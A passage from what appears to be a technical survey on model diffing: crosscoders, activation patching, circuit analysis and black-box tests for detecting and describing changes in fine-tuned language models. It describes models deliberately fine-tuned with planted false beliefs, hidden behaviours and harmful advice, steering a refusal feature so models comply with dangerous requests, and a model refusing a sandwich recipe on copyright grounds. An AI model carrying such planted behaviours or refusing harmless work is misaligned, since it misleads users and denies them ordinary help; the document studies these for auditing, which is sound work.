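To detect both problems, they calculate the multiple β of a supposedly new feature that best fits the base model's hidden states, then do the same for the fine-tuned model. If the ratio of the base model's β to the fine-tuned model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and if it is near 1, the feature is equally present in both. They calculate separate ratios for the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part that it missed to determine which of the two problems occurred.

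Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of texts. Small directions no longer shrink to zero, and two separate features take up twice as many of the kept places as one shared feature. They compared both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

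The remaining features were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false. Another had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which suggests that it responds to personal questions addressed to the model. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

The list of cleaner features is still incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they reconstructed. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different texts.

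### Small changes with large effects

Chat training changes a model's behaviour on nearly every prompt. Narrow fine-tuning, such as the bank's training on customer letters, may change the hidden states only slightly and on few tokens. A feature for such a change hardly improves the average reconstruction, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what the original and fine-tuned models share.

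Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to correct this. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a term that uses only the other 80% to predict the difference between the models' hidden states, a and b:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_fine-tuned − D_base) z‖².

Here z holds the activations of the non-shared features, and each D holds their directions in one model. Kassem and colleagues also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers, so the training texts included many examples of the new behaviour. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

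They tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest R.

| Fine-tuning | Model | Texts that activated the feature most | Effect of steering towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | Llama 3.2 | Cakes and oven temperatures | The base model agrees that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F |
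| A false claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban | Llama 3.2 | Votes on abortion | The base model stops rejecting the claim |
| Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it | Gemma 2 9B | Riddles about precious metals | Riddles in reply to unrelated prompts |
| A preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers | Qwen 2.5 7B | Cats and number patterns | Weak, except when the prompt asks about animals |
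| Harmful advice on money, health or sport (six models) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Cryptocurrency and manipulative role-play | Harmful suggestions, even from the base model |

The models trained on harmful advice also had a feature linked to refusals. Steering towards it made them refuse ordinary requests, and steering away from it made them comply with dangerous ones.

Kassem and colleagues chose these features because they seemed specific to the fine-tuned models, yet several of them also produced the new behaviour in the base model. The base model could already behave that way, and fine-tuning seems to have made the behaviour more likely. A feature with a high R therefore does not necessarily represent a new ability.

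Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models by the researchers' own criteria. A crosscoder that reserved shared features but lacked the new term succeeded on six. The paper credits two ordinary BatchTopK versions with four successes each, although it lists five for one of them. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the features, which makes relevant features easier to recognise.

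Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, to check that the method does not find differences where none exist. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all non-shared features. This test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical hidden states for the same text. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds.

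The paper also claims that the method works without the fine-tuning data. In the Kansas case, however, the fine-tuned model made the false claim even when steered *away* from the feature, which should have suppressed the claim. The effects in the base model did go in the expected directions, so the feature was probably relevant, but this is weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

### Comparing models that have no common ancestor

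The bank might replace its model with another developer's instead of fine-tuning it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to this case in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They divided the features into a shared group and a group for each model. A feature in one model's group has a direction of exactly zero in the other model. They matched up the models' different tokens, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of hidden states from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

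A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when steered towards the feature and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 judged that each feature strongly affected its own model and hardly affected the other.

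The other comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed an unexpected feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS. Steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering away from it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the protected text instead of reproducing it. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, but this is not independent confirmation, because that model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B.

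This design avoids the shrinkage problem, but it fixes the share of exclusive features in advance, at 5% in these comparisons, so the crosscoder has places for exclusive features even if the models hardly differ. In tests on artificial data, it found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Most of the exclusive features in the real models did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. They also note that an exclusive feature does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. Llama, for example, may also represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but in a different way.

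Which features appear also depends partly on chance. When the researchers trained the 5% version with three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. The bank's engineer should therefore train any crosscoder more than once before concluding that a feature is absent. Delta-Crosscoder would suit her own two models better, because in preliminary tests the divided design had trouble isolating what had changed between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

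## Do the internal changes explain the changed behaviour?

Suppose the bank's engineer trains a crosscoder on her two models and finds a feature for refund requests that is much stronger in the fine-tuned one. She also finds that attention to the word "refund" has increased. Either change could be why the model now flags twice as many letters, or both could be side effects of the training. Fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights at once, so the two models will differ in ways that have nothing to do with the extra flags.

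### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace questioned this kind of inference for text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with importance scores from gradients and from removing one word at a time, and found that the rankings generally agreed only weakly. For individual texts, they also often found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction when the rest of the trained model was kept fixed. They argued that if a model could give the same answer while attending to quite different words, its attention weights do not show why it gave that answer.

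An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so different weights can give nearly the same output when the vectors are similar. If "refund" and "fee" both have the value 2 (using one number instead of a vector), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In a recurrent network, neighbouring words can easily have similar vectors, because each vector carries information about the surrounding words.

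Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

They supported this with experiments. When they replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy hardly fell on some of the datasets. Attention contributed little to those tasks, so changing the weights there could not show whether attention explains anything. They also trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. They then tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones.

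Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction can be compatible with many attention patterns, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the pattern a model learns can still contain useful information about which words matter. Neither result establishes that a particular weight caused a particular prediction. Both studies also used a single attention layer, whereas a modern language model has dozens of layers with many heads each, so any one weight is further removed from the output. The engineer can use the increased attention to "refund" as something to test.

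### Copying hidden states between models

Activation patching is the most direct test. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Run the base model on a letter and save its hidden states at one layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same letter, replace its hidden states at that layer with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue as usual.
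3. If the model writes a reply, do the same for every new token.
4. Measure the behaviour B over many letters and calculate

recovery = (B_patched − B_fine-tuned) / (B_base − B_fine-tuned).

If the base model flags 20% of letters, the fine-tuned model 40% and the patched model 25%, the recovery is (25 − 40)/(20 − 40), or 75%.

The hidden states at layer 20 contain the combined results of layers 1 to 20, so copying all of them undoes the effects of fine-tuning in all of those layers. At the last layer, the patched model gives the base model's answer, so full recovery is guaranteed and the engineer learns nothing from it. To learn more, she has to copy something smaller, such as the hidden state of "refund" alone or the output of a single attention head.

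### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Researchers may also want to test the connections, or edges, between components. An edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, into the input of a later one. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers but tens of thousands of edges, and patching each one takes a separate run of the model.

Edge attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. One forward pass uses a normal prompt x, and the other uses a corrupted prompt x′ that lacks the information needed for the task. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

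score(u → v) = |average of (a(x) − a(x′)) · g|,

where a is the activation that the corruption changes, g is the gradient of the task measure with respect to the input of v, and the average runs over many prompts. If the corruption moves the activation by 2 units in a direction where the measure has a slope of 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. Like the gradient version of leave-one-out, this estimate can be badly wrong because of saturation.

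### Did the layers that changed most matter most?

Li and colleagues measured how far attention moved during fine-tuning and used edge attribution patching to find out whether the layers that changed most were also the most important. They studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, with two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and translation. To corrupt the prompts, they masked the words that expressed the sentiment, the answer where it appeared in the passage, or the whole English sentence to be translated. They then took the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores by layer.

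Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes. The layers whose attention changed most generally did not have the highest importance scores. In every model and task, hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak, but give no correlation coefficient.

Because the scores are estimates, the researchers checked them with real patches. When they replaced what the top 400 edges carried with values from the corrupted prompts, performance fell by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. Using only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of performance. The method finds important edges, but the large drops for random edges suggest that part of the damage comes from disturbing so many connections at once. The ranking also depends somewhat on how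 the prompts are corrupted. When the researchers masked sentiment words in GPT-2 Small's prompts with a different placeholder, such as "blank", the new edge scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the original ones.

These results are a good reason not to treat the size of a change as a measure of its importance. They do not show that the large changes were irrelevant to what the models learned, because the scores measure what matters to the fine-tuned model's performance, not what makes it differ from the base model. For example, a layer that recognises the word "refund" could be essential to both of the bank's models, and it would then get a high score even if it had not changed. All four models are also small and old, so the pattern may differ in current systems.

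Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what the changes do. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of the top 400 edges. Li and colleagues then froze the shared components while fine-tuning on the first task. In all nine cases, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. However, they do not report freezing the same number of unrelated components, which might also have helped because it would leave more of the base model unchanged.

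### A model that stopped recommending urgent care

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, patched hidden states between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on harmful medical advice that downplayed symptoms and discouraged people from seeking care. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy of the base model with the same settings on correct medical advice. They gave the models 93 prompts describing emergencies and searched the replies for phrases recommending urgent care.

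In the table, the changes for the two fine-tuned models are relative to the base model, and the changes for patched models are relative to the same model without the patch.

| Model | Hidden states copied in | Urgent care recommended | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 29.0% | – |
| Harmful | None | 10.8% | −18.3 (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Placebo | None | 36.6% | +7.5 (−4.3 to 18.3) |
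| Harmful | Layer 22, from base | 22.6% | +11.8 (2.2 to 20.4) |
| Harmful | Layer 3, from base | 7.5% | No significant recovery |
| Base | Layer 22, from harmful | 10.8% | −18.3 |
| Placebo | Layer 22, from base | 28.0% | −8.6 (−20.4 to 2.2) |

Even the base model recommended urgent care in only 27 of the 93 emergencies. The model may be too small to give good advice, or the phrase search may have missed some recommendations. Either way, the comparisons between models are more informative than the individual rates.

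Before patching, Ciaperoni and colleagues looked for differences between the models. For a prompt containing the words "mild" and "headache", they calculated integrated gradients in both models and subtracted one set of scores from the other. "Headache" had the highest score in the harmful model, but the score for "mild" had increased most, and this held for three training runs with different random seeds. Examining only the harmful model would not have revealed this increase. CKA showed that the hidden states had changed little in the early layers and diverged in the last three of the 24, most of all in layer 22.

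The researchers acknowledge that both findings are only correlational. They do not report either comparison for the placebo, so greater reliance on "mild" might result from any training on medical advice. The divergence in late layers is probably not specific to harmful advice, because Li and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on film reviews and translations.

Patching gives stronger evidence. Copying the base model's hidden states into layer 22 of the harmful model recovered 65% of the lost urgent-care advice. Another language model rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 5, and its average rating rose from 1.97 to 3.73, slightly above the base model's 3.57. The recovery was stable across three training runs, with urgent-care rates between 22.6% and 23.7%.

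Ciaperoni and colleagues infer from the failed patch at layer 3 that the effect is specific to layer 22. This doesn't follow, because a patch at layer 22 undoes changes made in layers 1 to 22, while a patch at layer 3 undoes only those made in layers 1 to 3. The patch at layer 22 would probably restore more advice even if the crucial change had happened in layer 10. Patching every layer in turn would show where the recovery begins.

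The best layer to patch was also less obvious in larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the hidden states differed most in the last layer, where patching is uninformative. The researchers therefore put all the numbers in the hidden states on the same scale and recalculated CKA. This pointed to layer 13 of 32 in Llama. In Qwen3-4B it pointed to layer 15, but patching there produced several unusable replies, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B it still pointed to the last layer, so they used the third-to-last. In all three models, patching made the replies more like the base model's and raised the safety ratings to near the base model's level. This suggests the result is not limited to one tiny model, but the researchers had some freedom to choose a layer that worked.

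### Why the placebo and the reverse patch matter

The placebo and the harmful model differ only in the quality of the advice in their training data, yet their urgent-care rates differ by 25.8 points (interval 14.0 to 37.6). This is strong evidence that the harmful advice caused the drop, and that fine-tuning on just any medical text would not have done so.

In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency. The base model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice hardly changed. A placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing did not respond significantly either, so the researchers conclude that the insensitivity is not specific to the medical training. Comparing only the base and harmful models could have misled readers into thinking that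 the harmful advice had taught the model to ignore such warnings. However, the interval for the difference between the two fine-tuned models runs from −12.9 to 7.5 points, so a real difference is still possible.

The placebo was less useful for testing the patch. When Ciaperoni and colleagues patched layer 22 of the placebo from the base model, its urgent-care rate did not rise. They take this to confirm that the patch acts specifically on the harmful change. But the placebo's rate was already above the base model's, so a patch that makes *any* fine-tuned model behave like the base model should lower it. The rate fell to 28.0%, close to the base model's 29.0%. This fall is not statistically significant, but it fits a general effect at least as well as a specific one.

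The reverse patch tests whether the harmful model's hidden states are enough to produce the new behaviour in the base model. With those states copied into layer 22, the base model's urgent-care rate fell to 10.8%, the same as the harmful model's. The patch could also have lowered the rate by damaging the model, since a model that writes nonsense would seldom recommend urgent care, but damage could not explain the rise after the original patch. The reverse patch also increased the similarity between the two models' replies from 0.72 to 0.79, which damage alone would be unlikely to do. The two patches are good evidence that much of the change in this behaviour is already present in the hidden states by layer 22.

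Ciaperoni and colleagues also looked for the training examples behind one harmful reply. They calculated the gradient of the loss for that reply and for each training example, then ranked the examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the reply's. A high similarity means that training on the example moves the weights in a direction that makes the reply more likely. The top example attributed breathlessness and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, to anxiety or muscle strain. The researchers would have to remove such examples and retrain the model to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

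### Three measures that disagree

In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) used LoRA to teach an 8-billion-parameter model about software for biologists, then applied three measures of importance to the same prompt. The prompt described a sequence of four programs that process genetic data, using a graph to show which files each program uses.

The first measure was the average attention that each program's name received. The second was the adapter shift, ‖B A e‖, where e is the name's embedding and B A is the LoRA update to the model's query weights. For the third, the researchers trained a mask to remove a few parts of the graph while changing the graph's text description as much as possible.

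| Program | Average attention | Adapter shift | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | 0.0015 | 0.0102 | Removed |
| Samtools | 0.0015 | 0.0031 | Removed |
| Gffcompare | 0.0010 | 0.0041 | Removed |

Samtools ranks above Gffcompare by attention but below it by adapter shift. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention failed to identify programs that mattered, since all the weights were below 0.002. But attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight in a 500-token prompt is 0.002, and low values are weak evidence for this conclusion unless other words received more.

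The other two measures do not establish importance either. The adapter shift was largest for Scallop, which appeared often in the training data, but a large update to a word's query vector may have no effect on the answer. The researchers trained the mask by comparing word frequencies in the original and masked descriptions, without using the language model, so the mask measures how much each part contributes to the wording of the prompt.

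The base and fine-tuned models listed the same four programs when given the full graph. When given the masked graph, the base model named only programs from the original sequence, while the fine-tuned model added others, including StringTie and Cufflinks. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model more likely to fill gaps with programs it had learned in training, although one prompt is very little evidence.

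### What does fine-tuning rewire?

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that models used before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that can perform most of a task without the rest of the model. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B and chose arithmetic tasks that it was bad at. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, rank-16 LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 78%.

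The researchers found the circuits by combining edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, using five points between the corrupted and normal activations. They kept the top 5% of edges. These circuits reproduced more than 70% of the model's performance before and after training.

During training, the edges in the circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components, mostly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections between components. But part of this difference comes from the method itself. An attention head with ten edges in a circuit remains part of it even if training replaces nine of them, so components tend to change less than edges.

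The researchers also tested whether the layers with the most changed edges were important for learning, by training the model again with a higher LoRA rank in the top five of these layers and comparing this with a higher rank in five random layers. They averaged the accuracies over five runs.

| Task | Five most changed layers | Five random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% |
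| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The most changed layers did better on every task. Some of this advantage may come from their learning rate, which was higher than that of the other layers in most of the tasks. Wang and colleagues do not state whether the random layers also received a higher rate. The experiment shows where extra training capacity helps, but this does not quite show that the rewired edges produce the right answers.

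This result can be consistent with the finding by Li and colleagues that the layers that change most are often not the important ones, because the two studies measured different kinds of change. Li and colleagues measured how much attention and hidden states changed, while Wang and colleagues measured changes in each edge's estimated effect on the answer. Attention can change a lot without affecting the answer, so a change in estimated effect is a better guide to what the model has learned.

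### From an observed shift to a cause

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining a change between two models, three of which directly concern causation. The internal difference should appear when, and only when, the behaviour changes. It should be specific to the training under study, which requires a placebo to test. Researchers should be able to alter the behaviour by intervening on the difference.

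The bank's engineer could meet these requirements with two further steps. For a placebo, she could fine-tune the base model on the same letters but with the base model's own labels, so that it would not learn to flag more of them. If attention to "refund" increased in the placebo as well, the increase alone could not explain why only her original fine-tuned model flags twice as many letters.

She could then copy only the base model's hidden state for "refund" into the fine-tuned model. Suppose the share of flagged letters falls from 40% to 25%, while the same patch for "account" lowers it only to 39%. If the reverse patch also makes the base model flag more letters, she has good evidence that the way the fine-tuned model represents "refund" causes many of the extra flags.

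A patch that changes nothing would be harder to interpret. If "refund" and the branch's letterhead are each enough to trigger a flag, patching either one alone will have no effect, just as removing one of the two payment dates had no effect on the refund decision. She would have to patch both together to see an effect.

Even a successful patch would not explain why fine-tuning changed the representation of "refund". Perhaps nearly every letter in the archive containing the word was labelled "complaint". To test this, the engineer would have to add refund enquiries to the training data, fine-tune the base model again and see whether the extra flags disappear.

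## Can the effects of fine-tuning be explained from outputs alone?

Patching hidden states requires the weights of both models. If the bank had fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's interface instead, its engineer could only send prompts to the two versions and compare the answers. Such comparisons can be used to detect that a model has changed, describe how its outputs differ, or explain which parts of a prompt now matter more. These tasks need different methods, because a test can show almost beyond doubt that a model changed overnight without showing what changed, such as that it has stopped recommending urgent care.

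### Has the model changed?

The engineer knows that her model changed, because she had it trained. Most users of an interface lack this knowledge, since providers can alter a model without announcing it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the question into a two-sample test. The user sends the same prompts to both versions and counts, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

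MMD = (mean matches within the first set) + (mean matches within the second set) − 2 × (mean matches between the sets).

Suppose two answers from the same version match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different versions match at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, before scaling. As in DBSA, shuffling the answers between the sets shows how large the statistic can get by chance. The user chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, for instance 5%.

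With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after a single pass through the data. This held when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a user can detect fine-tuning without knowing what the model learned.

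In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's interface to one model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave significantly different answers from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A detected change may be harmless, though. On a coding task, the size of the statistical difference explained only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

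Checking every hour with this test would cost over $100 a year per endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper test for interfaces that return log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. Identical requests return slightly different values, partly because the provider processes them alongside different traffic. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over several requests and compute

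S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are token i's averages in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again gives a p-value.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In a follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the first token of the answer. Their method looks for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature T, the probability of the first token in such a pair is

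p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

In an exact tie, p is 50%. If a tiny change to the model raises z₁ by 0.01, p becomes 50.25% at T = 1 but 99.995% at T = 0.001. The method finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It samples these prompts 50 times to get a reference, then samples them again later.

The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of samples. With two equally likely tokens and three later samples, this gives a false alarm 25% of the time, because that is how often three samples from an unchanged model are all the same token (2 × 0.5³). Ten later samples reduce this to 0.2%. In practice, the researchers averaged the differences over five prompts.

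The table compares the methods on slightly altered open-weight models. The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, 2025 comparison | 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra exam, 2025 comparison | Multiple-choice answers | 0.88 | $332 |
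| Log-probability tracking, 2025 comparison | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, 2026 comparison | Answers | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs, 2026 comparison | First token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The two comparisons used different sets of models, so small differences between their results mean little. In the 2025 comparison, LoRA was the hardest change for all three methods because it moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. However, these training runs were very short, with at most 512 examples and a very low learning rate, so a bank's fine-tuning would probably change a model more.

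Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They wrote to four of the providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The researchers could not confirm most of the changes, and their test cannot distinguish new weights from new server software.

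Neither cheap method works as published on GPT-6 Astra, because one needs log-probabilities and the other needs control of the temperature. Hidden reasoning also makes border inputs harder to use, since the user may never see the first token the model generates. Users of such models have to compare whole answers, which means paying for many more tokens.

### Putting the difference into words

Once the bank knows that two versions differ, it could have another language model read their answers and describe the difference. The danger is that a fluent description may fit only the few answers that the model read. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, address this by separating proposals from tests:

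1. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes ways in which they differ, such as "formal" versus "friendly".
2. Two other models judge new pairs of answers, scoring each pair 1, −1 or 0 according to which answer is friendlier. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as 0.
3. The method discards a proposal if the judges seldom agree or if the average score is too close to zero.
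4. GPT-4o then looks for further differences in the pairs that the surviving proposals fail to tell apart.

If one model is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs, the other in 20, and the rest are ties, the average score is 0.4. In a comparison of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4, the surviving descriptions predicted which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues also applied the method to answers by ChatGPT and by people, which 200 human readers had already compared. It found most of the differences the readers had noticed, but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts, which a judge without the relevant facts is unlikely to detect.

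Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a similar method on 1,000 real user prompts and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 others. For each hypothesis they report two figures:

frequency = (prompts on which the behaviour differs) / (all prompts),

accuracy = (differences in the predicted direction) / (prompts on which the behaviour differs).

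It is important to distinguish how often a hypothesis applies from how often it is right when it does. A Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave more harmful advice than the original on 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%), and the hypothesis was right about the direction every time. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt but was right only 51.7% of the time would have the same net score of 3.4 points, but would be nearly useless.

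The method failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is female. The method detected shorter, less detailed answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but not the assumption itself. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Prompts about clothes or family roles might have worked better, but an auditor would have to suspect something about gender to choose them.

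Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that passes both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder. It needs access only to the third model's internals, so it also works on closed models. It was about as accurate as the first method but gave narrower descriptions. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the first method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

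A method that proposes dozens of differences will find some by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore describes a stricter test. A judge reads one new answer at a time without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well it fits the hypothesis. A statistical test then compares the two models' scores, with a correction that limits the share of false discoveries. For the bank, this test could show that the new model mentions refunds more often in its replies, but not whether the word "refund" in a letter has more influence than before.

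### Comparing probabilities for the same text

The methods above compare texts that each model wrote. If the interface can score text that the user supplies, both versions can instead process identical text, and the user can calculate for each token

difference = log p_after(token | preceding text) − log p_before(token | preceding text).

Comparing a token's log-probability before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that would otherwise take many samples to detect. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a token from 0.1% to 1%. Its log-probability rises by 2.3, but in 100 sampled answers the user would expect to see the token about once after fine-tuning and probably not at all before. The comparison requires the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens, which may be missing if the interface returns only the top 20.

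*BehaviorBox* (2025) groups words that occur in similar contexts and to which two models assign different probabilities, then labels each group. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' token scores on a fixed collection of texts to infer what the fine-tuning was for. *Diff Mining* argues that this method works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the fine-tuning data also contains unrelated material, because it can use small changes in the scores of unlikely tokens. Differences in probability are not always informative, though. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they mainly found differences in formatting.

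*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tries to identify which task an attacker has altered in a model. It ranks tasks by how far the average next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's. The altered task was among the top three for 73 of 108 models, compared with only 25 when the ranking used hidden states and 29 when it used attention outputs. Both internal rankings placed the altered task in the top three for all 108 models when the researchers compared the change with the average change in clean fine-tuned models, but a real auditor would seldom have such models. The comparison probably helps because ordinary fine-tuning also changes hidden states a lot, and the clean models provide an estimate of how much change to ignore.

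### Which words matter more than before?

To explain a change in terms of the prompt, the engineer can run the same ablation on both versions and subtract the results:

change in effect(i) = effect after fine-tuning(i) − effect before fine-tuning(i).

Suppose a medical prompt describes a headache as "mild", and she measures how often each version recommends urgent care.

| | Without "mild" | With "mild" | Effect of "mild" |
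|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| After fine-tuning | 55% | 20% | −35 points |
| Change | −10 points | −40 points | −30 points |

After fine-tuning, the effect of the word "mild" is 30 points larger, up from 5 to 35. The table also shows that, of the 40-point fall on the complete prompt, 10 points remain when "mild" is removed and the other 30 depend on the word. Removing the word from the prompt and testing only the fine-tuned model would have revealed the 35-point effect, but not that 5 points of it were there before fine-tuning.

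Subtracting two effects adds up the noise from four percentages. With 100 samples for each, the standard error is

√((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.80)/100),

or 9.4 points, so the 95% interval for the growth runs from about 12 to 48 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 350 samples for each percentage, or 1,400 calls to test one word. Testing 30 words with 100 samples each takes 6,200 calls, and the engineer would also have to correct for the number of tests.

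The measured effect of a word also depends on the scale. When fine-tuning makes an answer very rare, no word can lower its frequency much further, so effects measured in percentage points shrink even if the model responds to words as before. The engineer can check for this by comparing odds, the chance of getting the answer divided by the chance of not getting it. In her example, "mild" multiplies the odds of urgent-care advice by 0.81 before fine-tuning and by 0.20 afterwards, so its influence has grown in odds as well as in percentage points.

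### Ten requirements for explaining a change

A larger effect for "mild" still does not fully explain why the model changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues assess how far each of their ten requirements for such an explanation can be met without access to the model's internals.

| Requirement | What it means | With prompts and outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Both versions get the same prompts and settings | Possible |
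| Localisation | The explanation identifies where the change lies | Weaker: finds parts of the prompt or topics, not layers |
| Contrastive relevance | The difference goes with the changed behaviour and not with stable behaviour | Possible, but coarser |
| Robustness | The result holds for paraphrases and repeated training | Possible in principle |
| Specificity | The cause is this training and not just any training | Needs a placebo model |
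| Causal verifiability | Someone can test the explanation by intervening | Weaker: can edit prompts, not hidden states |
| Operability | The explanation gives people a way to correct the behaviour | Weaker: instructions and filters, not changes inside the model |
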